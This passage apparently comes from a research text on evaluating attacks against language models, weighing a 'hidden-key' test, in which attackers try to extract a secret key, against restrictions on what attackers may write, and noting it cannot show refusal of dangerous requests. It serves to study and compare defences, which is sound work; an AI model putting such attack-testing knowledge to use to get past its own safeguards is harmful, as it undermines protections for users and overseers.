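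The objection is stronger against some simplifications than others. Limiting what the attacker may write, for example to a short addition to the prompt, could hide the weaknesses that separated the defences in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. The hidden-key test simplifies only the definition of success, leaving the attacker free to write anything, and would give researchers a sound way to compare attacks. It would not show whether a model that keeps a key hidden also refuses a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording, so a developer deciding whether to release a model would still need realistic attacks and people to check the answers.
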